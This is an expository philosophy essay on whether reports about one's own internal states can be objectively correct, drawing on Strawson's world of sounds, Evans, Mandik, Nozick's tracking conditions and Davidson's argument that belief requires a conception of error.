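# Whether a system's reports about its own internal states can be objectively correct

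## What it means for a report about oneself to be objectively correct

A self-report is a statement, gesture or other signal by which someone indicates their own state, such as being in pain, unsure of a name or convinced that a train has left. Doctors, pollsters and psychologists rely on self-reports, and philosophers have argued for centuries about how far to trust them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), René Descartes appears to have held that a person who clearly and distinctly judges that she is thinking cannot be wrong about it. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, reportedly did not trust people's descriptions of their own experience until they had completed 50,000 practice trials.

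The argument about trust rests on a question about objectivity. When a person, an animal or a machine indicates its own internal state, is there a fact, apart from the indication, that makes it right or wrong? An internal state here is any state of the system itself, such as a belief, a sensation, a memory or a pattern of activity in a network.

We can ask three questions about a report such as "I believe it is raining". The first is whether anything has to be true for the report to be correct. The second is whether the belief is independent of the report or the report somehow creates it. The third is whether the report tracks the belief, meaning roughly that the speaker would have said something else if she had believed something else. The answers can differ for the same report. A lucky guess about oneself is correct but doesn't track the state it describes. "I am thinking" is correct whenever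 anyone thinks it, but only because thinking it is already thinking, so what makes it correct is not independent of the report.

### Correctness conditions

A correctness condition is what must be true for a state or a report to be correct. The belief that it is raining is correct if it is raining. The report "I believe it is raining" is correct if the speaker believes at that moment that it is raining, whatever the weather. Someone who mistakes a garden sprinkler for a shower can therefore make this report correctly, even though the belief is false. The report would be incorrect, even in a downpour, if the speaker had formed no view and was only agreeing out of politeness.

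In everyday speech, people often use "I believe it's raining" as a cautious way of saying that it's raining, and a listener who answers "no, it's stopped" is not disputing anyone's psychology. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that we even answer the question of whether we believe something in the same way as the question of whether it is true. If someone asks whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the world and not my mind. The correctness of "I believe it's raining" depends on the speaker's psychology only when she uses the sentence to describe herself, however she arrived at it.

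A state is correctness-apt if it has a correctness condition, even when it is incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes a person who looks into a mirror without realising it. A red fish seems to be in front of her, but it is behind her. Her experience is inaccurate, which is possible only if there is some way things would have to be for it to be accurate.

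Something can mislead a person without being incorrect. A car in the driveway may lead a passer-by to think that the neighbour is at home, but if the neighbour has gone out on foot, the passer-by is mistaken, not the car. Similarly, when a flushed face leads an onlooker to conclude wrongly that a man is angry, the onlooker's error does not show that the face was an incorrect report of anger, because the face would have to be a report to be an incorrect one.

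Philosophers disagree about which states can be correct or incorrect. Beliefs and assertions clearly can be. A hope for rain has a content that can turn out true or false, but the hope itself is not false if the day stays dry. Perceptual experience is disputed. Charles Travis argues that seeing two people touch hands at dinner only presents a piece of the world to the viewer, and that any mistake lies in what the viewer takes it to show, such as that the two are lovers. Most recent writers on perception disagree, arguing that people readily judge some experiences accurate and others inaccurate, and can say what would have made the difference.

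A report about oneself can be correct even if no one can check it. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin that lands and is never looked at. It may be true that the coin landed heads, although no one can tell. This matters for self-reports because good checks on them are scarce. Psychologists have no workable measure of a person's attitudes that philosophers generally accept as overruling what the person says. That makes it very hard to find out whether a report is correct, but showing that there is no fact for the report to get right would take a further argument.

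### Facts, contents and methods

"Objective" applies to at least three sorts of thing. A method of inquiry is objective when the inquirer keeps her own interests and values out of it, as people ask journalists and scientists to do. A fact is objective when it holds independently of us. The content of a judgement (what the person judges to be so) is objective when its truth is not merely a matter of opinion or perspective.

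Whether a self-report is correct depends on its content and the fact it describes, not on the method used to reach it. Shamik Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, sets method aside, remarking that whether a figure is square does not depend on the values of whoever measures it, even if those values influence the measuring. Similarly, a man can misjudge whether he is jealous despite being impartial, or judge it correctly despite being vain.

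Facts are usually considered objective if they are, in some sense, independent of our minds. In *On the Objectivity of Facts, Beliefs, and Values*, Wolfgang Spohn says that one thing ontologically depends on another if it cannot exist without it, and that the objects we think of as objective do not depend on our minds in this way. He extends the idea to properties. A red tomato, for example, would still be red if nobody were there to see it.

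A test for whether a content is objective has to allow for false contents. "The Earth has two moons" is objective but false. Pete Mandik, in *Objectivity Without Space*, describes this as a problem for correspondence theories, on which an objective judgement must in some sense be about something objective. The difficulty is to keep that link while allowing that a judgement can be both objective and false. Dasgupta's account also allows for false objective judgements. He calls a judgement subjective if its truth depends on a point of view, as when two diners facing each other disagree about whether the salt is to the right of the pepper, or whether the asparagus is tasty.

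Self-reports are hard to classify on that account. "I believe it is raining" can be true when one person says it and false when another says it at the same moment, so its truth seems to vary with the point of view, as it does for the salt. But the only thing that varies is who the report is about. Once the speaker and the time are fixed, the report is true if that person believed then that it was raining, and false otherwise. Anyone else can ask in the third person whether the speaker believed this, and may be able to answer. If reflecting something about the speaker is enough to make a statement subjective, then every self-report is subjective simply because it is about the speaker, and nothing follows about whether it can be wrong.

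### In the mind, but not there because anyone thinks so

A more tempting argument is that beliefs and pains exist only in minds, while objective things exist independently of minds, so a report about a belief or a pain has nothing objective to be right about.

John Searle (2014), in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, replies that the argument confuses two senses of the word. Pains, tickles and itches are subjective in their mode of existence, since they exist only when a human or animal experiences them. Claims about them can still be objective in the sense that a fact settles whether they are true, which is why a science of pain is possible. Spohn similarly sees no reason to deny that his perceptions exist objectively, though he grants that they depend on his mind. He describes having a belief as "just as objective as any other fact".

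These replies seem right, but Spohn's own test does not explain why. He also says that a tomato's *looking* red to him is not objective, because it depends on his existing, being awake and not wearing coloured glasses. But his beliefs depend on his existing too, so if dependence on a mind prevents the tomato's look from being objective, it is hard to see why the same isn't true of his beliefs.

Mandik distinguishes mind-dependence from representation-dependence. A thing is mind-dependent if it cannot exist unless some mind exists. It is representation-dependent if it exists or holds only because someone represents it, or is disposed to represent it, as doing so. In Mandik's first approximation, something is representation-dependently F when it is F if and only if some person represents it as F; he then loosens this so that a disposition to represent it as F is enough. Whatever is representation-dependent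 is also mind-dependent, since representing takes a mind, but the converse is false. My thought that grass is green depends on a mind, because there is no thinking without a thinker, but it can exist without anyone, including me, thinking about it. Thinking about it would be metarepresentation, a representation of a representation.

Mandik extends the point to the belief that vanilla ice cream is better than chocolate. This is a fair candidate for a subjective belief, because its content is a matter of taste. But whether he has the belief may well not depend on anyone's representing him as having it. So "I believe vanilla is better than chocolate" can be true or false even if there is no fact about which flavour is better.

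A report is not subjective just because it describes a mental state. Its objectivity would be threatened if the state depended on being represented. If believing that it is raining consisted in taking oneself to believe it, for example, the report would have nothing further to match. Some philosophers hold a similar view, called the constitutive view, on which being in a mental state and believing that one is in it are not wholly separate facts. Conscious sensation is harder to classify than belief. According to one family of theories, a state is conscious because some further thought or perception represents it, or because it represents itself. On those theories, a conscious pain could not exist without being represented, but it could exist without anyone reporting it or classifying it as "pain".

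A judgement can depend on a point of view without depending on a mind. Dasgupta notes, for example, that left and right depend on where one is sitting, which is not a mental property.

### Independence and tracking

The same idea gives a test for a particular self-report. Here, independence means that the system can be in the state without reporting it and can report the state without being in it.

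If "report" means only speech, people can easily be in a state without reporting it, by keeping quiet, or report a state they aren't in, by lying. The philosophically interesting version concerns sincere judgement, spoken or not. Can someone believe that it is raining, take an umbrella and avoid the puddles, without judging or even tending to judge that she believes it? Can she sincerely judge that she believes it when she doesn't? A state is self-intimating if nobody can be in it without judging that they are, which rules out the first case. The judgement is infallible if nobody can make it without being in the state, which rules out the second. A strictly representation-dependent state, one that exists if and only if someone takes it to exist, would rule out both.

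In some cases, the state can occur without the report, but the report cannot occur without the state. People often think without judging that they are thinking, but nobody can judge "I am thinking" without thinking. A judgement like this lacks what Christopher Peacocke calls minimal objectivity, which a judgement has when making it does not in general make it correct. The judgement is still true, but getting it right is no achievement, and it would be odd to cite it as evidence that people know their own minds well.

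When a report is caused by a distinct state, independence is almost unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection points out that a stroke or neurosurgery could break any such causal link, however reliable it normally was.

Independence leaves open whether the report is any good. For that one needs tracking, an idea that Robert Nozick introduced in his theory of knowledge. Applied to self-reports, it comes to a pair of conditionals:

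- if the system were in the state, it would make the report;
- if it were not in the state, it would not make the report.

Nozick's conditions concern what would happen in other situations as well as the actual one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them in terms of close possible worlds, which are situations reasonably similar to the actual one. A belief that is true by accident fails the conditions because the person would still hold it in some close situation where it is false.

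Tracking and independence are compatible. Independence requires only that a report could fail to match the state in some possible circumstances, perhaps ones in which a neurosurgeon intervenes, while tracking requires that the two match in circumstances similar to the actual ones. A good thermometer tracks the temperature of a room even though its reading and the temperature are distinct.

Suppose a bored man fills in a questionnaire by ticking boxes at random and happens to tick "agree" beside a statement he agrees with. His report is true, but it doesn't track his opinion, because he could just as easily have missed the box while agreeing or ticked it while disagreeing. A woman who says "fine, thanks" whenever someone asks about her health does slightly better, because she reliably says it when she is fine. But she also says it when she is ill, so she fails the other conditional, and her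 answer carries no information about her health. If we ask her only when she is fine, we can't distinguish her from someone whose answers track how she feels, however many correct reports we collect.

Nozick refined the conditionals to handle cases such as that of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet she surely knows that he is well, because she has just looked at him. Nozick therefore held the method fixed. If her grandson had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed. The method matters for self-reports too. A woman may learn that she is angry by feeling it, by seeing her face in a mirror or by being told, and one of these methods may track her anger while another does not. Even when a report tracks a state, the state may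 not have caused it, since a common cause might produce both. Grounding, which requires the report to depend causally on the state it describes, is therefore a stronger condition than tracking.

### What makes a report introspective

The woman at the mirror reports her anger correctly, and her report may track it very well, but few philosophers would say that she has introspected. The Stanford entry gives three minimal conditions on an introspective process. It must aim, at least in the first instance, at judgements about the mental, so "it feels as though my arms are crossed" can qualify but "my arms are crossed" cannot. It must concern only one's own mind, so a method that worked equally well on other people would not count. And it must concern what is happening now or has just happened. I may know that I was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but today I can introspect only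 my present memory of it.

Many philosophers also require that the process behind a report be direct, take some effort, or detect a state that was already there. Requiring detection excludes some true reports. If I say that I have a mental image of a pink elephant, and form the image as I speak, my report is correct even though I didn't detect an existing image.

For comparing people with animals and machines, an introspective report is a report of one's own current or very recent internal state that is not based on observing one's behaviour from outside. This definition leaves open whether the reporter has a mind in any richer sense, and whether introspection gives privileged access, a way of learning about one's own states that outside observers with the same evidence lack.

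Different cases test different parts of this account. A thought experiment about a missing coin and research on animal perception both bear on correctness conditions, specifically whether a creature's states can be correct or incorrect if it has no grasp that things may differ from how it takes them to be. Three cases concern independence: P. F. Strawson's imagined world of pure sound, where a listener has no space in which to place what he is not hearing; a diarist who records a private sensation, where the correctness condition itself is also in doubt; and a rational man who cannot introspect his own beliefs. The evidence on tracking comes from experiments with animals that may decline a memory test, people who misreport their reasons and experiences, and language models, which are computer programs that learn to produce text. Researchers plant a concept in the models' internal activity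 or ask them about their own knowledge and preferences.

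## Independence in a world of sounds alone

When someone stops noticing a toothache, she doesn't suppose that it continues in another room, as a radio might. If objective things are those that go on existing elsewhere while nobody perceives them, then toothaches and beliefs are poor candidates, and reports about them seem to have nothing objective to get right. In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson argued that objectivity is tied to space. He imagined a being that experiences only sounds and asked whether it could think of anything as existing unheard.

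Cheng and Snowdon (2019), in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on objectivity and space, quote Strawson's definition of "objective", which contrasts oneself and one's own states with anything else one experiences or might experience. A being that has a use for this contrast has what Strawson calls a non-solipsistic consciousness. Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, explains that Strawson's "true solipsist" has no use for a distinction between himself and other things. He does not hold the usual solipsist doctrine that nothing exists except himself and his states.

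### From unheard sounds to places

Strawson had already argued that we pick out most other things by referring to material bodies. A death, for example, is always the death of some creature. He turned to sounds to find out whether a way of thinking that didn't include bodies could still include objective things. Sounds differ in pitch, loudness and timbre, so they provide more material for this test than smells or tastes. He also held that sounds have no direction or distance of their own, and that we hear them as near or far only because we have learned to connect them with touch and movement.

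That last claim is doubtful as an account of human hearing. *Restricted Auditory Aspatialism*, a paper on spatial hearing, opens with a walker who hears a tone like a kettle's whistle. The tone sounds rather far away, though the walker has no idea what causes it. But the thought experiment requires only a listener who doesn't hear sounds as coming from anywhere, even if no human could be one. Strawson's student Gareth Evans named this listener Hero.

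Hero can tell one sound from another by noticing interruptions. If a C sharp plays, stops and plays again, he has heard two sounds, and if it never stops, he has heard one. To think of a sound as objective, though, he must think that it can exist unheard. Strawson reasons that if it can, Hero could hear it, stop hearing it for a while and then hear it again. So Hero must be able to think that this is the very sound he heard before and not just another like it, which Strawson calls reidentification. It depends on the difference between numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, and qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike, as two copies of a book can be.

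Suppose Hero knows a symphony in four movements. He hears the first movement until a much louder noise covers it, and when the noise stops he hears the fourth. We would naturally say that a single performance continued under the noise. We would be less inclined to say so if silence had separated the two movements. We know that loud noises drown out quiet ones, but Hero has no obvious way to know this. He has heard only some music, then a noise, then more music, and he needs a reason to think that he was failing to hear something.

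In ordinary life, there are sounds I don't hear now because I am not where they are audible. Strawson considers whether Hero could instead explain unheard sounds by a failure of his own hearing, and rejects the idea because Hero couldn't tell whether his hearing was failing or the sounds themselves were fading. We can usually tell by moving. If the radio grows faint as I leave the kitchen and is as loud as before when I return, it was probably playing at the same volume all along.

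Strawson therefore tries to give Hero a substitute for space by adding a master sound, a background tone that is always audible and whose pitch can rise and fall. In Mandik's illustration, Hero hears a performance of the *Ode to Joy* while the master sound is at C sharp. As the master pitch rises, the *Ode* fades and a piece by Bach grows louder. As the pitch falls again, the Bach fades and the *Ode* returns. Hero can now treat each pitch of the master sound as a location and suppose that both performances continued while he travelled between them.

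The master sound also gives him a rule for counting performances. If he leaves a piece at one pitch and finds it again on returning to that pitch, he has heard the same performance twice. An exactly similar piece at a different pitch is another performance.

### Can Hero do without the space?

Mandik disputes the claim that anything that can exist unperceived can also be reidentified. A flash of lightning may occur when no one is looking, but nobody can see the same flash twice. The same is true of the first moments of a computer starting up on a particular morning. Mandik also borrows the philosopher Chase Wrenn's example of the nihilon, an imaginary particle that vanishes once someone has finished perceiving it for the first time. Nihilons can exist unperceived, but nobody could perceive the same one twice.

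These examples refute the claim that we could perceive every objective thing more than once. They are less effective against the idea that a being must be able to reidentify some things before it can think of anything as existing unperceived. We believe in unseen lightning partly because we later find scorched trees, which we can return to. A being that had encountered only nihilons would have no evidence that any of them had existed before it encountered them.

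Evans offered another way to think of something as existing unperceived without reidentifying a particular. It may rain all afternoon although I notice the rain for only a few minutes. I can believe this without counting rainstorms or deciding whether the rain at four o'clock was numerically the same as the rain at two. Bayne objects that this changes the subject, because Strawson was asking about objective particulars. But Evans's example is the more useful model for self-reports, because a man can truly say that he was anxious all afternoon without any way to count anxieties.

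The other step, from reidentification to space, is weaker still. Evans pointed out that Strawson's rule for counting performances makes no use of the order of the pitches. Mandik illustrates this by replacing the master tone with three unrelated backgrounds, a washing machine, a saxophone and a crying baby. Hero can count two hearings of the Bach as one performance if the baby is crying both times, and as two if he hears the baby once and the washing machine once. A space needs dimensions, and these backgrounds don't lie along any. Mandik adds that even Strawson's original version would show only that Hero needs an ordered series of pitches, which is not a space either.

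Evans also objected that if the background is part of what Hero hears, two performances with different backgrounds don't sound exactly alike, so Hero has no case of things that are alike in quality but different in number. Mandik answers that Hero can hear the background and the music as separate sounds, perhaps because their timbres differ, and can notice that the music is the same in both cases.

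Mandik credits Joe Ullian with another objection, that in such a world there is hardly a fact about whether Hero has heard one performance or two. Mandik suspects that Strawson would agree. He reads Strawson as asking what experiences would give Hero a use for a rule about sameness, even if adopting the rule is partly a decision. This is a fair reply for Strawson's purposes, but it leaves less independence than one might hope. Hero could misapply his rule by misremembering the background, but if the rule is only a stipulation, no further fact about performances could make the rule itself wrong.

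### Evans's two arguments

In *Things Without the Mind* (1980), Evans argues that Hero still lacks a concept he needs, that of several things existing simultaneously. In his view, to think of the *Ode* as playing unheard is to think of it as playing at the same time as whatever one does hear. Someone who cups a small cube in her hands can feel all its sides at once, whereas a blind man who runs his hands along a large table learns its shape one edge after another. Evans holds that Hero's experience is always like the blind man's, so Hero never has occasion to apply a concept of things that exist together and could not acquire one.

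Mandik replies by imagining a simpler concert. Hero has heard the honk of a baritone saxophone alternating with the ding of a xylophone, and one day he hears the sound that both would make together. He might take it for a new sound, a "donk", or he might conclude that he is hearing both at once, because he has often heard the honk and the ding separately. Mandik grants that Hero would have no reason to conclude this if he had only ever heard them together.

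The reply seems right about simultaneity, and Strawson's own story supports it, since Hero always hears the master sound along with anything else. But Hero's sounds lack a layout like that of the visual field, where two red patches that look exactly alike can still be side by side. This relation doesn't follow from the character of either patch, and Strawson thinks it important that sight presents such relations all at once. Mandik answers that loudness can supply relations of this kind. If Hero counts only pitch and timbre as part of a sound's own character, then the character of two sounds doesn't determine which is louder. Still, hearing one sound as louder than another gives Hero no reason to believe in a sound he isn't hearing.

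Evans's other argument addresses that belief directly. Suppose the master pitch has risen and the *Ode* is now inaudible. If Hero believes that it is still playing, his belief seems to amount to the conditional that he would hear it if he went back to the earlier pitch. Bayne traces Evans's worry about such conditionals to Isaiah Berlin's criticism of phenomenalism, the view that talk about material objects is really talk about actual and possible experiences. On that view, to say that there was a brown table in the empty room next door is to say what an observer would have seen. Berlin thought that an ordinary person would find this troubling, because if there was no observer, there seems to have been nothing in the room.

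A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because of the way its material holds together. Evans thinks that sensory properties need the same sort of ground. For an apple to be red, he says, is only for it to be such that it would look red in normal conditions. We can't make sense of the colour "as we see it" being there unseen, but we can make sense of something unseen in the apple that would make it look red. According to Evans, this causal ground must consist of spatial properties such as shape and the arrangement of parts. Nothing in Hero's world could be such a ground for the *Ode*.

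Mandik thinks that the phrase "as we see it" is ambiguous. If he describes a chair as Swiss, the chair as he describes it is a Swiss chair, and it remains Swiss when he stops talking. On another reading, "the chair as he describes it" means the chair while someone is describing it, and the chair cannot be that way when nobody is. Similarly, if seeing a chair is representing it as brown, the chair can still be as we see it when no one is looking.

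This removes the appearance of contradiction but leaves part of Evans's question open. A chair is Swiss because someone made it in Switzerland, however anyone describes it. If being brown consists only in being disposed to look brown, we can still ask what in the chair underlies that disposition. Mandik also objects, though only in passing, that even if sensory properties need a causal ground, Evans has not argued that the ground must be spatial. This objection is more damaging, and it is the one that matters for self-reports. A person's disposition to feel anxious in lifts may well have a ground, and we can believe in that ground without knowing its shape.

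### What the predicate picks out

Mandik's alternative, the predicational theory, makes the objectivity of a statement depend on its predicate. "a is F" is objective when the property of being F is representation-independent. "Jane is a mammal" is therefore objective, even if it is false because Jane is a robot. "Jane is beautiful" is subjective if beauty depends on the beholder. But "Beauty is a subjective property" is objective, because whether beauty depends on the beholder doesn't itself depend on the beholder.

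Mandik (2000), in *Objective Subjectivity*, argues that whether a judgement is subjective depends on its predicate, not on the name in front of it. If so, a self-report is not subjective merely because it uses "I". Other philosophers have located subjectivity in words like "I" and "here", whose reference shifts with the speaker. On that view, the philosopher William Lycan's "I have a moustache" is subjective and his biographer's "Lycan has a moustache" is not, although the same moustache makes both true.

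Unless some version of the constitutive view is correct, a belief can exist without anyone thinking about it, so "I believe it is raining" is objective by this test. The test does not involve space.

Strawson also held that anything we think of as existing unperceived must be elsewhere. Mandik offers himself as a counterexample. He can conceive of lying unconscious in a locked, dark cellar for several hours while nobody perceives him. He would then exist unperceived without being anywhere other than where he was. A defender of Strawson might reply that a cellar is a place, and that we imagine the scene as it would appear to someone who opened the door. The example therefore leaves open whether we could conceive of unperceived existence without any idea of space, but it does show that a thing can exist unperceived without being at a distance from the person who has stopped perceiving it. We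 would want to say the same of a belief that its owner isn't currently thinking about.

Mandik suggests that Strawson and Evans overlooked this because they did not distinguish two kinds of independence. A thing can be independent in that it lasts while nobody perceives it, or in that it is neither oneself nor a state of oneself. My beliefs are states of me, so they cannot be independent of me in the second sense. Strawson's 1959 definition therefore prevents any self-report from being about something objective, but only because it defines the objective as distinct from oneself and one's own states. His later book on Kant, *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), has a definition that allows more room for self-reports. Cheng and Snowdon quote a passage in which a judgement about an object is objectively valid if it holds independently of the particular state of awareness that produced it. "I believe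 it is raining" could meet this condition, because the speaker may have held the belief before she considered the matter and may still hold it after she turns to something else.

Mandik's theory awkwardly requires an objective statement to have a subject and a predicate, which some signals lack. A parrot trained to say "red", "blue", "square" and "round" when such things are present would make the same four sounds for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle. It would indicate which features are present without attributing any of them to a particular thing. Mandik classes all such signals as subjective and gives "It is raining" as an example of the same form, which is a strange way to classify a remark about the weather. The requirement would also rule out many self-reports, since a groan or a press of a lever has no obvious grammatical subject. It seems better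 to keep the condition on the property and drop the condition on structure. If a groan indicates pain, that pain depends no more on anyone's thinking it exists than the pain described by "I am in pain" does.

Even with that change, the theory can't fully account for self-reports, because it examines the property and not the act of reporting it. "I am thinking" passes Mandik's test, but judging it makes it true, so it lacks what Peacocke calls minimal objectivity. A judgement can also be minimally objective and fail Mandik's test. Peacocke considers the classical view that an apple's being red consists in facts about possible experiences of it as red. On that view, whether the apple is red depends on minds, but judging that it is red doesn't make it red, so the judgement is minimally objective. For an independent fact to determine whether a self-report is correct, the property must not consist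 in being represented, and the judgement must not make itself true.

### What Hero could conceive

Mandik's criticisms would be strongest against an account of what makes a thing or a statement objective. But Strawson described his project as an account of "the actual structure of our thought about the world", a phrase that *Strawson on individuals* (2009) quotes from his book. He asks whether Hero could *think* of sounds as existing unheard. Gomes, discussing *The Bounds of Sense* in *Unity, Objectivity, and the Passivity of Experience*, observes that a subject may have thoughts that in fact concern independent things without being able to think of them as independent. Mandik himself says his arguments leave open the possibility that creatures must acquire a concept of space before they can acquire a concept of objectivity.

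The spatial requirement is best defended as a requirement on the thinker. When Hero stops hearing the *Ode*, he has to decide whether it has stopped or he has lost contact with it. To understand the difference, he needs some idea of what conditions, besides the *Ode* playing, must hold for him to hear it. Evans similarly said that thinking of something as mind-independent requires a simple theory of perception, in which the thing and the experience of it are distinct. Thinking of things as located in space readily gives us such a theory. We know that we must be near enough to a thing and facing the right way to perceive it, and we can often check whether it is still there by going back.

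It is harder to show that only space could do this. A person who changes television channels can easily believe that the film continues on the channel she left, even if the channels don't seem to her to be arranged in any space. Mandik's washing machine and crying baby would serve Hero in much the same way. The defence therefore supports a system of conditions for gaining and losing contact with things, of which our space is the most familiar example. Strawson might not have minded this much, as he was content to give Hero an analogue of space made of pitches.

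Cheng and Snowdon set out Quassim Cassam's framework, which separates the claim that objective experience requires space to exist from the claims that it requires an idea or a perception of space. They also mention a possible real counterexample in people with Bálint's syndrome, who can see only one object at a time and cannot tell where it is. Philosophers disagree about whether these patients refute the spatial requirement for vision. Even if they do, someone who developed the condition as an adult would presumably still have an idea of space from earlier life, so we couldn't learn from such a case whether Hero could manage without one.

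If the defence succeeds, it limits who can think of their own reports as made correct or incorrect by something independent. Other subjects' reports could still be correct or incorrect in that way, and Tyler Burge criticises this whole tradition for demanding too much of the perceiver. However, the requirement might also apply to making self-reports at all. Strawson came to hold that a subject can ascribe experiences to herself only if she has experience of an objective world. Bennett, in *Strawson on Kant*, notes that Strawson thought full self-consciousness ordinarily requires having a body in that world as well. If Strawson is right, a being without any conception of an objective world couldn't report its experiences, even unreliably.

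One argument for this starts from the words we use. To report an experience as of a red chair, I need the concept of a chair, and to have that concept I must understand that chairs can exist unseen. Gomes objects that perhaps one can have the concept of a chair without understanding this. Gomes adds that even if our own experience presents us with chairs and trees, the argument gives no reason to think that every self-conscious being's experience must do so. Gomes instead proposes that anyone who ascribes experiences to herself must be able to think of them as passive, meaning that their objects bring them about in her.

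Hero may be able to get some way towards this without space. Strawson allows him to distinguish changes he makes in the master pitch from changes that merely happen. Hero would express the distinction by announcing the first kind as intentions and predicting the second. But suppose he cannot even do that, and only makes a certain signal whenever he hears the *Ode*. He has no use for a distinction between "the *Ode* is playing" and "I am hearing the *Ode*", so he can't intend the signal to mean one rather than the other. An outsider could still play the *Ode* too softly for him to hear and observe that the signal stops. The signal would then match whether Hero hears the *Ode*, not whether it is playing, although Hero has no idea that the two can differ.

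## The missing coin and the claim that belief requires a conception of error

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that something can have beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be false, so he would have denied that Hero's signal reports anything. If Davidson was right, a creature without that understanding can't state anything, even about itself.

Davidson first tied thought to language in *Thought and Talk* (1975), arguing that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can think. He admits in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) that this left many readers unpersuaded. The book reprints "Rational Animals" (1982), in which he tried a different argument, along with later essays that develop it. His claim concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. The belief that a tooth is infected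 is a propositional attitude, unlike a toothache.

### From a barking dog to an empty pocket

In Norman Malcolm's example, a dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it paws at the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching could rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

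Davidson asks exactly which belief this would be. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and a person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. For the dog, it is hard to say what would make one description of the belief right and the other wrong. It is also doubtful that the dog can think of anything as a tree, since that seems to require many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and can burn. Davidson grants that these points suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language.

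Davidson also grants that we explain what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and that we have no practical alternative. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and they would be wrong even if they had no better explanation. Davidson therefore looks for something that thought requires and only language can supply.

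In Davidson's example, I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find no coin. I am surprised, which I couldn't be if I had no beliefs, although something might still startle me. According to Davidson, surprise requires me to be aware of a contrast between what I believed and what I now believe, not just to have the first belief and then lose it. I must therefore come to believe that my earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief, and I can't have it without the concept of belief.

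Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, separates several versions of the argument. Slightly rearranged, the version that goes through surprise is:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs can be surprised.
3. A creature that can be surprised has the concept of belief, because being surprised involves believing that an earlier belief was false.
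4. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
5. Therefore, a creature that has any propositional attitude has language.

The version that goes through objective truth is shorter:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of objective truth, meaning that it understands that what it believes may be true or false whatever it believes.
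3. A creature that has the concept of objective truth has language.
4. Therefore, a creature that has any propositional attitude has language.

Davidson thinks that anyone who has the concept of belief also has the idea of a reality that a belief may not match, because a belief is a state that can be true or false. He doesn't claim that we reflect on everything we believe. I can believe that there is a coin in my pocket without believing that I believe it, as long as I have the concept of belief.

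These arguments are famous for linking belief to language, but the link between belief and the idea of error matters more for self-reports. If the last premise in each list is false and the others are true, some animals without language might have beliefs, but only if they understood that they could be wrong.

### Does surprise need a belief about a belief?

Davidson's description fits someone who says "I was sure it was here", but a surprised person may be thinking only about the coin and where it went. When I find my pocket empty, I may try the other pocket, feel for a hole in the lining and wonder whether I spent the coin on the bus. I must have expected to find the coin, or the empty pocket would not have surprised me, but I need not have thought of myself as having expected it.

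The same is true of an example that Davidson takes from Donald Weiss. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it out, but it is no softer than when it was cold. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces, then sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much larger fire, heats the metal again and hammers it out. Weiss concludes that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson complains that Weiss's wording begs the question, but agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts.

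Arthur may well have been thinking hard, but we need not suppose that he was thinking about his beliefs. He could have reached his solution by thinking that fire softens metal, that this piece hasn't softened, and that a hotter fire might soften it. He is troubled by a conflict between a general rule about metals and a particular piece of metal. He can give up or amend the rule without thinking of it as something he believed.

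Some devices revise a representation without even this much thought. A car's navigation system may show the car on a motorway, receive a new position from the satellites and move the marker to a road that runs alongside. The system has compared its stored position with the new data and corrected it by replacing it, without representing the earlier position as a false estimate.

If surprise is only a response to a mismatch between expectation and input, then it doesn't require the concept of belief, and the third premise is false. Davidson can avoid this by reserving the word "surprise" for cases in which someone realises that she was wrong. The third premise is then true by definition, but we need a reason to accept the second, that every believer is capable of surprise in this sense. Davidson says that a creature could not have the general stock of beliefs that any belief requires unless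 some surprises made it aware that it had been wrong. But his own account of the coin distinguishes surprise from simply dropping one belief and forming another, and he doesn't explain why a creature could not get by with such changes alone.

### Roskies's three readings

Roskies argues that "concept of belief" could mean three things, and that the argument fails on each of them.

On the most demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it can attribute false beliefs to others. In one test of this ability, a child watches someone put an object away and leave the room. Another person then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Many psychologists think children acquire this ability at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. So having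 beliefs doesn't require the concept in this sense. Other psychologists, including Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, have reported signs that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If that is right, the concept doesn't require language.

Either finding would refute Davidson's argument as a whole, so Roskies doesn't have to decide between them. But if two-year-olds have beliefs and no concept of false belief, believers don't need the concept. If infants have the concept before they talk, Davidson is wrong about language but may be right that every believer has some grasp of error.

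On the least demanding reading, having the concept of belief means understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks this is probably what Davidson meant, because he links the concepts of belief and objective truth so closely. She cites experiments by Karen Wynn on infants as young as five months to argue that this understanding doesn't require language. Wynn showed an infant a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, there were either two toys or only one. The infants looked longer when there was only one, and they also looked longer at wrong results for other sums and subtractions involving up to three objects. Experimenters have found that monkeys and other primates also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

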